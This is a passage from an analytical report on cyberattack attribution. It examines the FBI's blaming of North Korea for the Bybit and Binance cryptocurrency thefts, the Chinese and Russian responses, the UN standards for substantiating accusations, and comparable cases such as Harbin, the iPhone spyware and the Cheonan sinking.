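| Use a mixer, which pools many people's coins | Payments in and payments out | Which payment out matches which payment in |
| Cash out through an exchange or broker | The coins' arrival | The customer's name, which only the exchange or broker may know |

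Mixing stolen coins with others also makes the totals disputable. Suppose an address holds 300 legitimate coins, receives 100 stolen ones and then pays out 100. An analyst who spreads the stolen coins evenly over the balance counts 25 of the coins paid out as stolen. One who assumes the oldest coins leave first counts none, and one who assumes the newest leave first counts all 100. The three analysts agree about every payment but report different totals. An official in Beijing could therefore reasonably question an American figure for the amount laundered without having any reason to doubt that coins moved from Bybit to the listed addresses.

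Analysts also rely on commercial databases that label addresses as belonging to an exchange, gang or broker. These labels are conclusions, and the companies that sell them may not publish the reasons behind them. A Chinese or Russian analyst could repeat the tracing and still reject some of the labels.

A thief could plant a false trail, as the forger of Olympic Destroyer planted a false header. Rewriting old payments on a large blockchain is impractical, but anyone can send coins to any address without the owner's consent. To frame North Korea, a thief could send part of the loot to a wallet that investigators already associate with it. Spending coins from that wallet is much harder, because it takes the private key. Payments out of a suspect wallet are therefore better evidence than payments into it, though a professional launderer may hold the keys to a wallet that several gangs use.

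### What the ledger leaves out

Tracing might show that the Bybit thieves used a wallet that somebody had also used after an earlier theft. Like the matching code in the Sony case, this would only link one crime to another. Investigators need other kinds of evidence to link the wallets to people, and those people to a government.

The FBI disclosed a little of this in an earlier case. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* describes the 2024 theft of 4,502.9 bitcoins from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. The FBI and Japan's National Police Agency traced the theft to TraderTraitor. The FBI said the hackers had tricked their target into downloading a malicious program disguised as a job test. The UN Panel of Experts had described a similar approach to the Redbanc employee in Chile. A fake job test leaves no record on a blockchain, but specialists who have the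 program and the messages can compare them with material from other hacks.

The Bybit notice contained nothing comparable. Fortune (2026) later reported, citing the FBI, that the hackers had broken into the laptop of a software developer at an outside company whose platform Bybit used, and had stolen the developer's login details. That explains how they got in, but many hackers steal passwords this way, so it doesn't by itself identify them.

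We do not yet know whether or how Beijing and Moscow responded to the Bybit accusation. Until someone checks the two foreign ministries' briefings from late February and March 2025, the case can't be counted as either a reply or a silence.

### The theft from Binance

Hackers robbed Binance on or about 29 October 2026. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, put the loss at about $6.3 billion. The company suspected that someone had compromised an engineer's laptop, used it to reach part of its systems and submitted withdrawals from there. It had found no sign that any private keys had leaked. Binance named no culprit and said it was working with law enforcement "to confirm the identity of these criminals". It promised to cover all the losses and to publish a detailed technical account once it had verified the facts.

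Binance said within days that it had replaced 90 percent of the stolen funds, according to *ФБР обвинило КНДР во взломе Binance* (2026), a report on the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az.

Because the payments were public, TRM Labs, an American firm that traces cryptocurrency, could reconstruct the theft almost minute by minute. Radcliffe summarises its work in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. About a day and a half before the theft, the main operator received three small withdrawals from Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. The hackers tested their code on one wallet and began the main theft four hours later.

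Between 8:05 and 8:09 p.m., the hackers sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to a single address from five of Binance's "hot" wallets, which an exchange keeps online for everyday withdrawals. They left only the minimum balance in each wallet. A minute later they were emptying wallets on two other networks. At 8:20 they took over a bitcoin wallet, sent themselves 18,270 bitcoins and divided them into lots of 1,000 and 100. Last, they took 612.7 million USDT, a token designed to be worth one dollar, and 46.4 million of another coin.

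Anyone can check those amounts and times. The speed and the neatly emptied wallets suggest that the hackers had prepared software for the job, which many skilled criminals could have done. Identifying whoever paid for the preparations might lead investigators to the thieves, but the money came from small withdrawals from Tornado Cash, a mixer built to hide the origin of coins.

TRM Labs attributed the theft to TraderTraitor before the FBI did. Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, which represents British banks, also told Newsweek on 30 October that she believed North Korea was behind it. Radcliffe's summary of the TRM trace does not include the evidence the firm used to link the payments to North Korea. It is also unclear whether the firm and the FBI worked independently.

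By the time Binance issued its statement on 30 October, it and its partners had frozen about $3 billion of the stolen assets. The American government had not yet accused anybody. The companies could act without knowing which state, if any, had sent the thieves, because the ledger could show them that the coins were stolen and where they were. The FBI's later request to block the thieves' addresses would have made just as much sense whatever the thieves' nationality, although a North Korean connection gives companies an extra reason to comply, since American sanctions forbid them to deal with the country.

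### The FBI accuses North Korea and the president hesitates

On Saturday 31 October the FBI said that North Korea was responsible and again named TraderTraitor. The FBI had worked on the case with the US Secret Service and the tax authority's criminal investigators. They had watched the thieves convert the stolen assets, mainly into ether, Ethereum's currency. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reported thousands of transfers that looked automated.

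The FBI also published addresses, as it had after the Bybit theft, but only two this time, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *ФБР утверждает о связи взломщиков Binance с КНДР* (2026). The shorter list made little difference to tracing the funds, because an analyst could start from Binance's own wallets. A longer list would not have helped to show who held the keys either. The FBI accused North Korea within about two days, compared with five for Bybit, and news reports of its announcement mention no malware, customer records or intercepted messages.

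On 30 October, before the FBI's announcement, President Trump said that Washington was looking into the attack and did not know whether North Korean hackers were behind it, according to *Trump, Binance saldırısını incelediğini, Kuzey Kore bağlantısını bilmediğini söyledi* (2026), from the Turkish news site Haberler. He still sounded unconvinced the next day, after the announcement. "We don't know if it's North Korea," he told reporters at his Florida estate, adding that if it was, he would take the matter up with Pyongyang, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026).

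After the Sony hack, Obama had repeated the FBI's accusation on the day the FBI made it. Trump may not have read the FBI's statement, or he may have wanted to protect the chance of another meeting with Kim Jong Un, whom he had met three times in his first term. His Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said the same day that Trump remained open to talks. Trump's remark does not weaken the FBI's evidence, because he gave no reason to doubt it. But the remark made it harder to persuade other governments of the accusation, because those that preferred to wait could now cite the American president's own uncertainty.

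### Mao Ning's answer

On Monday 2 November, a reporter from Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about two matters at once. Eastmoney's *朝鲜是全球最大加密货币交易所遭黑客攻击的幕后黑手？* (2026), reposted from the Shanghai news site The Paper, gives the whole exchange.

The reporter first asked about a North Korean missile test on 31 October, saying it had broken UN resolutions. Mao said China had noted the reports, as well as Pyongyang's repeated statements about American, South Korean and Japanese military activity. She hoped the parties would face the root of the problem and work for a political settlement.

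The reporter also asked what China thought of the Binance theft, the FBI's accusation and Trump's plan to discuss it with North Korea. Mao answered in one sentence, in Chinese: "On your second question, we are not aware of the situation." *朝鲜是全球最大加密货币交易所遭黑客攻击的幕后黑手？* (Meng, 2026) quotes her in almost the same words but leaves out the missile question, so its readers could not compare the two answers.

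On the missile, Mao used the standard diplomatic phrase "noted the reports", which acknowledges news coverage without accepting that it is true. She could have said the same about Binance without conceding anything, but either chose not to or had no instructions to.

She may have meant that China had no information of its own about who was responsible, which may well have been true. She can hardly have meant that the ministry had never heard of the theft, since it was the largest cryptocurrency robbery in history and the reporter had just described it to her. She neither accepted nor rejected the FBI's conclusion, and she did not ask for more facts, as someone withholding judgement would. It would be wrong to report that China "denied" or "doubted" North Korea's role.

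### Kim Yo Jong's denial and the Chinese press

North Korea answered the same day. Its state news agency carried a statement on 3 November from Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a department director in the ruling party's Central Committee. *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes her calling the accusation "a trite provocation". The Chinese news site iFeng printed the full text in Chinese in *金与正回应“币安加密货币被盗与朝鲜有关* (2026).

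Kim called the American claim an absurd rumour and nothing new. She said Washington blindly blamed North Korea for every large cybercrime and had done so over Bybit the year before. She called this a grave political provocation and said North Korea opposed both malicious acts in cyberspace and attempts to politicise them. She also warned that the hostile American attitude gave North Korea matters to "reconsider", but did not say what they were.

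She then hinted at another suspect. She said the Trump administration had announced soon after taking office that confiscated cryptocurrency would go into a national reserve. She suggested that asking who would end up with the Binance money if it were recovered might give a clue to who was behind the hack.

In March 2025 Trump did order officials to build such a reserve from bitcoin that the government had confiscated. But the order also lets them return assets to identifiable victims of crime, and in this case the victim is known. Even if Washington could keep the money, that would give it as much reason to catch the thieves as to commit the theft. Kim offered no evidence that Washington had stolen anything. She was right that people should watch where the money goes, and her own government's specialists can also do that using the public ledger.

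Kim's statement contained nothing that investigators could use. She did not propose a joint investigation, as North Korea had in 2014 over the Sony hack, or ask to see the evidence, as one of its diplomats had in 2017 over WannaCry.

Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported her denial on 3 November in at least three languages. Wang (2026) wrote a short Chinese version from Pyongyang, *朝鲜驳斥美方加密货币盗窃指控*. Xinhua published an English version, *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026), and an Arabic one, *مسؤولة بارزة في كوريا الديمقراطية ترفض تشهير الولايات المتحدة ببلادها* (2026), later in the day. The English version ends by noting that Binance had reported the loss of more than $6 billion. Xinhua was therefore telling foreign readers about the event by Tuesday morning, although China's foreign ministry had said on Monday afternoon that it was "not aware"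 of it.

This coverage does not show that China shares Kim's view. Xinhua attributed her claims to her, although the English headline uses "defamation" without quotation marks. All three versions also omit her hint about Washington, which Xinhua could have used to suggest that Americans had robbed Binance themselves. In 2017, by contrast, state media had eagerly shifted the focus of the WannaCry story to the NSA's leaked tool. Perhaps an editor thought the idea about Binance too far-fetched, or Beijing did not want a quarrel. But news agencies also cut long statements for length, so the omission is not strong evidence of either motive.

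Still, readers who relied on these Xinhua reports would have learned about the FBI's accusation mainly from the person denying it.

### Scepticism in Russian state media

No official Russian statement about Binance has been found, but the search was narrow. One news search for a foreign ministry reply returned only media reports, and nobody separately checked the Kremlin's statements.

Russian state media were less reserved. RIA Novosti reported on 1 November that the FBI had linked the thieves to North Korea "without providing evidence". *ФБР официально обвинило КНДР во взломе Binance* (Petrov, 2026), published on the state broadcaster's site Vesti, used nearly the same phrase, as did the TASS report that Vesti.az relayed. RT's *В ФБР заявили о якобы связи похитивших деньги у биржи Binance* (2026) put "allegedly" in its headline. These outlets may have copied one another or followed the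 same house rule, so the repetition does not show that several newsrooms had each examined the FBI's case and found it unsupported.

The phrase is partly right. The FBI had published nothing to show that North Koreans controlled the two addresses, so RIA Novosti's complaint was fair on that point. But the addresses are evidence of where the stolen coins went, and RIA Novosti itself went on to mention them. It also linked to the FBI's statement.

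Life.ru, which receives Russian government money, led its article *Трамп заявил, что США не знают, причастна ли КНДР к взлому Binance* (2026) with Trump's admission that the US did not know whether North Korea was involved in the Binance hack. Two days later, RIA Novosti reported Kim's denial in *Пхеньян ответил на слова США о связях взломавших Binance хакеров с КНДР* (2026).

In 2014 the foreign ministry's spokesman complained about missing evidence. A similar aside in a news report does not commit the Russian government to that view and should not be treated as Moscow's rejection of the evidence, even though the government owns or funds the outlets that printed it.

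### Why Beijing said less than in 2014

Mao had about as much time to prepare as Hua Chunying had in 2014. The FBI accused North Korea over Sony on a Friday and over Binance on a Saturday, and each spokeswoman answered the following Monday. Hua's request for sufficient facts was vague, but it committed China to the idea that facts would matter. Mao's "not aware" answer gave Washington nothing to respond to, except perhaps by offering China information about the theft.

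Beijing faced different pressure in 2026 than in 2014, though. In 2014 Hua had to respond to an American request for help and reject a suspicion about Chinese networks. In 2026 the FBI asked cryptocurrency companies for help, and Trump spoke of talking to Pyongyang. Early reports mention neither an American request to Beijing nor an accusation that Chinese citizens took part in the Binance theft. This fits Beijing's response to the Bangladesh Bank theft, when it is known to have answered only the claim about Chinese hackers.

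Mao's brevity could reflect indifference, since China outlawed cryptocurrency trading in 2021 and Binance had promised to cover its customers' losses. But Beijing has reasons to care whether its neighbour has just acquired $6 billion, far more than the MSMT says North Korea stole in all of 2025. Even if Mao was indifferent, she could have said that China had noted the reports, as she had just done about the missile.

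Mao had reason to be cautious about the facts. The accusation was two days old, the published evidence did not implicate a government, and President Trump was unsure. She had better grounds than Hua for asking to see more evidence, but she did not ask. She also did not quote Trump, which would have been the easiest way to justify waiting.

Her answer fits better with a wish to stay out of the matter, since "not aware" discouraged further questions. The reporter had asked her to comment on both an ally's guilt and a possible conversation between Trump and Kim, and almost any reply could have annoyed Washington or Pyongyang. Even acknowledging the reports might have led to a question about the Chinese traders whom the MSMT accuses of turning stolen coins into cash.

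Mao may also have been unprepared for the question. North Korea tests missiles so often that the ministry keeps a reply ready, but her notes may not have covered a theft that the FBI had attributed over the weekend. If she gave the same answer to a follow-up question weeks later, lack of preparation would no longer explain it, and reluctance would be the most likely remaining reason.

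## The standard of proof China and Russia ask for, and the one they use as accusers

Mao Ning did not ask for evidence about the Binance theft, but Chinese and Russian officials often do ask for it in other disputes. They can cite a UN report on how states should behave in cyberspace, which Washington and London also accepted. Experts from 20 governments finished it in June 2015, six months after the quarrel over Sony. The group included experts from China, Russia, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and it worked by consensus, so any of them could have blocked the report.

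### The sentence of 2015

In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), the experts warned that an indication an operation started from a state's territory or equipment "may be insufficient in itself to attribute the activity to that State". They also noted that "accusations of organizing and implementing wrongful acts brought against States should be substantiated".

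The warning suited China, which had objected in December 2014 to suggestions that the Sony hackers had worked through Chinese networks. The sentence about substantiation drew immediate attention, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* commented on it.

The report's wording supports arguments both for and against treating the sentence on accusations as binding. In the same paragraph, the experts wrote that states "must" meet their obligations under international law, but they used "should" for accusations and only "noted" the point. However, they put the sentence in their chapter on international law, not in their list of eleven voluntary norms. The General Assembly later called by consensus on all UN members to be guided by the report, so the sentence is more than the private opinion of 20 experts.

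The experts did not define "substantiated". They did not say how much proof is needed or who must see it. A government that shows its evidence only to its own ministers, or to five allies, could claim to have substantiated an accusation, while the accused state could reply that it had seen no evidence. The sentence also covers only accusations against states, so Britain's statement blaming "North Korean actors" for WannaCry arguably fell just outside it.

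One of the voluntary norms addresses the same problem from the accuser's side. After an incident, states should consider all the relevant information before they accuse anyone, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the consequences. The norm does not specify what evidence they should show.

### What the experts added in 2021

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by a later group with experts from 25 states, repeats the sentence almost word for word. It adds that holding a state responsible involves "complex technical, legal and political considerations", which is true but gives little guidance.

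Their guidance on the voluntary norms is more useful. Read together, the paragraphs come close to a procedure:

- The victim notifies the state from whose territory the activity is coming.
- That state acknowledges the notice and makes every reasonable effort to help establish whether anyone has committed a wrongful act. By acknowledging the notice it does not accept what the notice says.
- The competent authorities of the two states consult.
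- The victim weighs the technical details, the scale and impact of the attack, the wider context and the results of the consultations, and supports its assessment with "substantiated facts".

These steps are voluntary, and the experts did not present them as a fixed sequence. They also wrote that cooperation between national emergency response teams, the technical units that deal with hacks, can help states "substantiate their concerns and findings before reaching a conclusion on an incident". Elsewhere they wrote that, to build trust, it is important for states to voluntarily publish the "evidence base and data supporting decisions".

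This procedure would have suited one part of the Sony case well. Sony's computers had contacted a Chinese internet address, so Washington could have notified Beijing about it. Beijing could have acknowledged the notice and looked into who was using the address without taking a position on North Korea's guilt. The procedure suits the main suspect less well, because notifying Pyongyang first also warns the hackers that somebody has found them.

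UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, divides attribution into technical, legal and political aspects. The experts left open whether they wanted proof that a certain group wrote the malware, that a state was legally responsible for the group, or that a public accusation was a wise response. "Substantiated" could apply to the first two but hardly makes sense for the third.

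### Four governments read it

Moscow treats the sentence about accusations as a rule. In December 2018 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that listed rules, norms and principles for states. China supported the resolution, and the United States and Britain opposed it. The list included the sentence about accusations and dropped the words "the Group noted", but kept the word "should".

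Washington and London deny that states have any legal duty to publish their evidence. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in a November 2016 speech that no international obligation required a state to reveal its evidence before taking appropriate action, though he allowed that there might be political pressure to disclose it. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, took the same view in May 2018 and added that a state need not make its attributions public at all.

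Beijing has expressed its reading mostly through spokespeople, who ask for facts. Neither Beijing nor Moscow appears to have proposed a threshold of proof, such as probable cause, or a list of the records an accuser should hand over.

The American and British position is stronger under current law, because the words "noted" and "should" are hard to read as creating a duty to publish evidence. But the legal right to keep evidence secret is little help to a government that wants action from China, or from any other state that does not trust it. Egan himself pointed out that a state may choose to reveal evidence to persuade others to join it.

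### No test by 2026

A working group open to every UN member took over the subject in 2021 and adopted the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) by consensus in July 2025. The states reaffirmed both expert reports, so the sentence about accusations still stands. They discussed several of the voluntary norms again in detail, but not the one about weighing information after an incident, and their sections on norms and international law give no guidance on how much proof is enough. They expressed concern about rising cryptocurrency theft but did not say who was responsible.

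In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), Australia regretted that the report left out language on the law of state responsibility that many states had asked for. Niger wanted more concrete guidelines on attributing cyber attacks, with clear practical cases. Niger had also joined China and Russia in a group statement on the report, so the wish for a usable standard extends beyond Western governments.

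Russia's delegation complained instead that some non-governmental organisations and technology companies had used their access to the talks to spread "unsubstantiated accusations against distinct States". It also said that existing international law does not automatically apply to cyberspace, and called for a new treaty. This position fits poorly with Russia's support for the 2015 sentence, which the experts offered as part of their views on how existing law applies. A treaty could resolve the tension by making the sentence an obligation, but negotiators would then have to define what it requires.

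The working group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian association's account, reports that Russia again pressed for binding agreements. According to the United Nations' transcript of the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the American delegate said that a binding agreement was impossible while some members were attacking others. The delegate said the United States would work to "specifically identify" the states and groups responsible, and would make states that used hacking to hurt others "pay a heavy price", but did not say how Washington would prove its case to other members. Iran's delegate had just listed "false flag operations and fabricated attribution" among the threats for the new body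 to study.

Any of these governments can block the others, because the members agreed that the United Nations mechanism would make all its decisions by consensus. China guards that rule closely. When the members discussed topics for a new expert group, China's delegate objected to letting the chair choose those that seemed to have the most support, because that would amount to a kind of vote. The expert groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. Such a body could produce a shared threshold of proof only if the United States, China and Russia all wanted one, and there is little sign that any of them does.

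A directory of official contacts looks more promising. Russia proposed it, the UN opened it in May 2024, and Russia now wants to improve it. Governments can use it to reach another country's diplomatic and technical officials after an incident. The working group's members said that technical requests sent this way "should be factual and objective in nature", and the UN secretariat has drafted a template for messages. An American official could in principle use the directory to send China a list of addresses and login times without accusing anyone in public, but the Chinese official who received it would not have to say what the list proved.

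In the same talks, the working group's members agreed on the need to secure AI systems and the data used to train them, though the paragraph on this does not mention model weights. Russia said it was disappointed by attempts to treat AI as an independent topic within information security. It would therefore object to an American proposal in this forum for a special rule on AI theft before anyone had discussed evidence.

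### China accuses the United States over Harbin

China also makes accusations, so its own evidence can be compared with the standard it asks of others. On 3 April 2025 two Chinese technical bodies, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and a national laboratory for computer virus prevention, published a report on cyber attacks during the Asian Winter Games, held in Harbin that February. They counted about 270,000 attacks from abroad on the Games' systems and traced most of them to American IP addresses.

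A Chinese state radio journalist summarised the finding to the foreign ministry as a strong suspicion that the US government was connected with the attacks. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Concerning Cyber Attacks from Abroad* (2025), spokesman Guo Jiakun expressed "grave concern" and called the United States and some of its allies the main source of the attacks.

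Less than two weeks later, Chinese officials stated the suspicion as fact. Harbin's police put three people on a wanted list, describing them as NSA agents, and also named two American universities. Asked about this, another spokesman, Lin Jian, said that during the Games "the U.S. government launched cyber attacks" on the Games' information systems and on critical infrastructure in the province (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents*, 2025). He did not say what had confirmed the suspicion since 3 April.

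The police account carried by state media described attacks on the Games' registration systems, servers rented covertly in Europe and Asia, and encrypted data sent to Windows computers, perhaps to activate hidden back doors. It did not explain how the police linked the rented servers to the three employees they named. The FBI's complaint against Park Jin Hyok had gaps, but it did set out the links it relied on.

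The counts by country are weaker still. They show where traffic appeared to come from, and China's own expert had agreed in 2015 that such evidence may not be enough. Large totals also usually include automated probes that any server on the internet receives. China is inconsistent about whether the apparent source of an attack shows who is responsible. In April 2025 Guo counted American allies among the sources of the attacks. In August the Cyber Security Association of China described two American attacks that it said had passed through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands. Guo then spoke of the United States using its allies as "springboards", in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025). This time he rightly did not treat the German or Dutch addresses as evidence against Germany or the Netherlands.

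On the day the association's disclosure appeared, Guo called it the "latest evidence" against Washington, whereas Hua Chunying had wanted "complete" facts before judging the Sony case.

### The case of the National Time Service Center

China made a better-documented accusation in October 2025. Its civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. Power grids, banks and telephone networks depend on accurate time, so an intruder there might be able to disrupt them too.

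According to the ministry, the hackers began stealing data from staff members' phones in March 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers from April 2023, and deployed 42 hacking tools between August 2023 and June 2024. A technical report released with the accusation named several of the tools, listed server addresses, and compared one program with DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit. The Shadow Brokers had leaked DanderSpritz in 2017 along with the exploit that later spread WannaCry.

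That is evidence, but anyone could have downloaded DanderSpritz after the leak. A program that extends the toolkit in ways that seem to need the original source code would be stronger evidence than one that only resembles it. An outsider would need the program files, not just their names, to judge which kind the Chinese analysts had found.

No independent laboratory is known to have confirmed the Harbin or Xi'an accusation. In 2024 the American security company SentinelOne reviewed earlier Chinese claims about American hacking and concluded that they relied heavily on documents and tools others had already leaked, with little new technical evidence. SentinelOne has an interest in the matter because it competes with Chinese firms and sells to Western customers, and its review came before both of the 2025 cases. Its criticism applies fairly well to the Harbin accusation but less well to the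 Xi'an one, which contained more material a specialist could use than the FBI's notices about Bybit and Binance did, leaving aside the stolen coins.

The accusations could still be true. The NSA's job is to break into foreign networks, and a rival power's time service is a plausible target. But the evidence given for them falls well short of the "complete" facts that Beijing asked of others.

### Russia and the iPhones

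On 1 June 2023 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had uncovered an American spying operation against iPhones. It said several thousand phones were infected, some of them belonging to foreign diplomats in Russia, and that Apple had worked closely with the NSA. Apple denied this. In its statement, the FSB did not include any malware or addresses, or explain how it had identified the Americans.

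The same day, Kaspersky disclosed that it had found unknown spyware on its own employees' iPhones. An invisible message could infect a phone without the victim clicking on anything. Kaspersky published the web domains that infected phones contacted and a way to check a phone's backup for traces of the spyware. By the end of the year, its researchers had described the whole attack, which used four previously unknown flaws. Apple, which the FSB had accused of complicity, fixed the flaws and credited Kaspersky's researchers with reporting them, in effect confirming the technical findings.

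Kaspersky did not say who was responsible. One of the flaws involved an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. The researchers wrote that they did not know how the attackers had learned of it, though that knowledge could look like evidence of inside help.

| Accusation | What the accuser published | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Winter Games, April 2025 | Totals by country, three names, two universities | Very little |
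| National Time Service Center, October 2025 | Dates, names of tools, server addresses, a comparison with a leaked toolkit | The addresses, and the comparison if the files are available |
| iPhones, the FSB, June 2023 | A statement with a rough number of victims | Nothing |
| iPhones, Kaspersky, 2023 | Domains, a test for infection, the flaws themselves | Most of the technical findings, but Kaspersky named no state |

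There is excellent evidence that iPhones were infected, but almost no published evidence that the United States was responsible. The FSB, perhaps to protect its sources, published none of the "direct evidence" that Moscow had said was missing in the Sony case.

### What China says when it is the accused

China responds much more sharply to accusations against itself than to those against North Korea. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals, two of them officials, over a series of hacks that included a breach of the US Treasury. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025), Lin Jian called the accusations "groundless" and the United States "the No.1 'hacking empire' in the world". He rejected the evidence and then turned to the accuser's conduct, to use the same terms as for the replies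 about North Korea.

In July 2026 the United States and Paraguay spoke of a threat from Chinese hackers. Lin replied that Washington was spreading false information for political purposes, and he urged other countries not to become its "accomplices", according to the state-run Global Times' *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes* (2026). In the reported remarks he did not ask for evidence. He objected to the accusers' political motives, and evidence of hacking would do little to answer that objection.

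The August reply was the fullest. On 26 August the US Justice Department announced that, with a court's permission, it had seized web domains belonging to two hacking platforms. It said hackers working for the Chinese state had used the platforms against American critical infrastructure. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reports Lin's reply the next day. He said that China had noted the reports, that the American statement lacked factual evidence, and that, by contrast, there was "irrefutable evidence" of American hacking. His main example was the Time Service Center.

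Lin answered within about a day, which was hardly enough time to have the American material independently examined, though Chinese officials might have known from their own files whether the charge was true. Like Hua in 2014, he did not identify a gap in the case, such as a missing log or a doubtful link between the domains and the Chinese state.

He had one fair complaint, that the United States had not responded to any of the cases China had disclosed. In April 2025 he had said that China had raised its concerns with Washington "through various means". If those included proper notice of activity coming from American territory, Washington should have acknowledged it and tried to help, under the 2021 guidance. Whether Washington replied in private is unknown. In public, American officials tend to answer Chinese accusations by pointing to Chinese hacking, the same deflection they dislike from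 Beijing.

When China is accused, its spokespeople call the accusation baseless or invented. But neither Hua, on Sony, nor Mao, on Binance, declared North Korea innocent. Beijing seems unwilling to risk its own credibility by backing Pyongyang's denials, which leaves it slightly more room to change its mind.

### What Chinese and Russian companies have found

China and Russia could learn about the Lazarus Group without relying on American investigators, because companies in both countries have tracked it for years.

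Kaspersky has come closest to naming North Korea. In April 2017 it published a study of the hackers behind the Bangladesh Bank theft. Its researchers had found a brief connection from a North Korean internet address in the records of a server the hackers used to control their malware. They said the hackers might have connected from North Korea, somebody might have planted the connection to frame the country, or a person there might have reached the server by accident. They considered the address an important clue but did not claim that it settled who was responsible.

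A cautious investigator should write this way, but the wording also suits a Russian company that has to work within the limits of Russian foreign policy. It is difficult to tell from outside which reason explains it. Kaspersky was equally cautious about the iPhones, when naming the United States would have pleased Moscow, which is some evidence that its caution is genuine.

The Chinese companies are vaguer about countries. Qihoo 360, one of China's largest security firms, lists the Lazarus Group under its own label, APT-C-26, and has analysed its attacks on cryptocurrency businesses. QiAnXin, another large firm, has described the group as having a suspected "north-east Asian background", which could include South Korea and Japan. It dates the group's activity to 2007 and says the group turned towards banks and cryptocurrency exchanges after 2014, much as Western companies do. Chinese analysts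 therefore recognise the group, follow its malware and agree about its targets, but do not name a state.

Neither the Chinese nor the Russian government is known to have cited these companies' work on Lazarus to accept or dispute an accusation against North Korea. Beijing does use the companies in other disputes. In 2022, Qihoo 360 worked with the virus response centre on a report accusing the NSA of hacking a university in Xi'an, and Chinese officials repeated the report's findings.

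Chinese officials could therefore ask Qihoo 360 or QiAnXin whether the malware from a new theft matches the Lazarus samples the companies hold. Beijing already accepts these companies' findings when they accuse the NSA, and their answer would not depend on the FBI's claims.

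## Whether rival states have ever established the facts together

In 2010 Russia sent its own experts to examine wreckage offered as evidence against North Korea. Neither Moscow nor Beijing is known to have sent experts to examine the evidence for any of the hacks. The wreckage came from the South Korean warship Cheonan, which an explosion broke in two near the disputed sea border on the night of 26 March, killing 46 sailors. South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo and invited Russia and China to check the evidence.

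### The investigation of the Cheonan

South Korea ran the inquiry into the sinking of its warship Cheonan and held the wreck. The Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group's *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* (2010) lists 50 South Korean experts, three of them recommended by parliament, and 24 foreigners from the United States, Australia, Britain and Sweden. Canadians also took part. Apart from the United States itself, Sweden was the only foreign country involved that had no military alliance with Washington. No Chinese or Russian expert was in the group.

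The *Special investigation of the sinking of the Republic of Korea ship Cheonan* (2010), by the United Nations Command, the American-led force that oversees the southern side of the Korean armistice, sets out the investigators' evidence. They considered 15 possible causes and ruled out 13, leaving a mine and a torpedo that exploded beneath the hull. On 15 May trawlers brought up a torpedo's propellers, motor and steering section from the seabed at the site of the explosion. The parts matched drawings that North Korea had given to foreign buyers, and a marking in Korean script resembled one on a North Korean torpedo that South Korea already had. The investigators also said a few small North Korean submarines had left port two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it.

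Outsiders could measure the propellers and compare them with the drawings, but they had to take the intelligence on submarine movements largely on trust, much as they did the FBI's secret evidence on Sony.

North Korea called the findings a "sheer fabrication" in a statement reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2010), and offered to send an inspection group. South Korea replied that the matter should go through the bodies set up under the armistice, which North Korea had abandoned in the 1990s. North Korea refused and demanded evidence "with no shred of doubt", a stricter standard than criminal courts use. The two sides never agreed on terms for a visit. North Korea made a similar offer four years later, when it proposed a joint inquiry into the Sony hack.

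The United Nations Command then reviewed the case in a week, using a written standard of proof. It required "clear and convincing" evidence, which leaves an objective person with no serious or substantial doubt, and concluded that the evidence met even the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt. No government was as exact about its standard of proof when it blamed North Korea for the Sony hack or WannaCry. But the reviewers were officers from South Korea and friendly countries, and they worked mainly from South Korean and American reports, so the demanding standard does little to reassure a sceptic who distrusts the reviewers.

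Swedish, Swiss and Polish officers from the armistice's neutral supervisory commission watched the review. They attended everything except the intelligence briefing. The Swede received an edited version of it, and the other two heard selected parts. They found the work professional and objective, and agreed that the sinking involved a breach of the armistice, "based on the information made available". They also asked for better access to secret material in future and recommended inviting the North Korean and Chinese armies to pursue the investigation through the armistice's mechanisms.

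### Russia inspects and China stays away

Russian naval experts worked in South Korea from 31 May to 7 June. They planned to examine the wreck, the torpedo and the site (Na, *Seoul asks Beijing to come and check sunken Navy ship*, 2010). They took samples home, and a senior Russian legislator said the Defence Ministry would report in July (RIA Novosti, *Russian Defense Ministry to report on Cheonan sinking in July*, 2010). No official report has come to light. In late July the head of the Russian navy said only, "We still have questions" (Kang, *Seoul denies report on Russias Cheonan assessment*, 2010).

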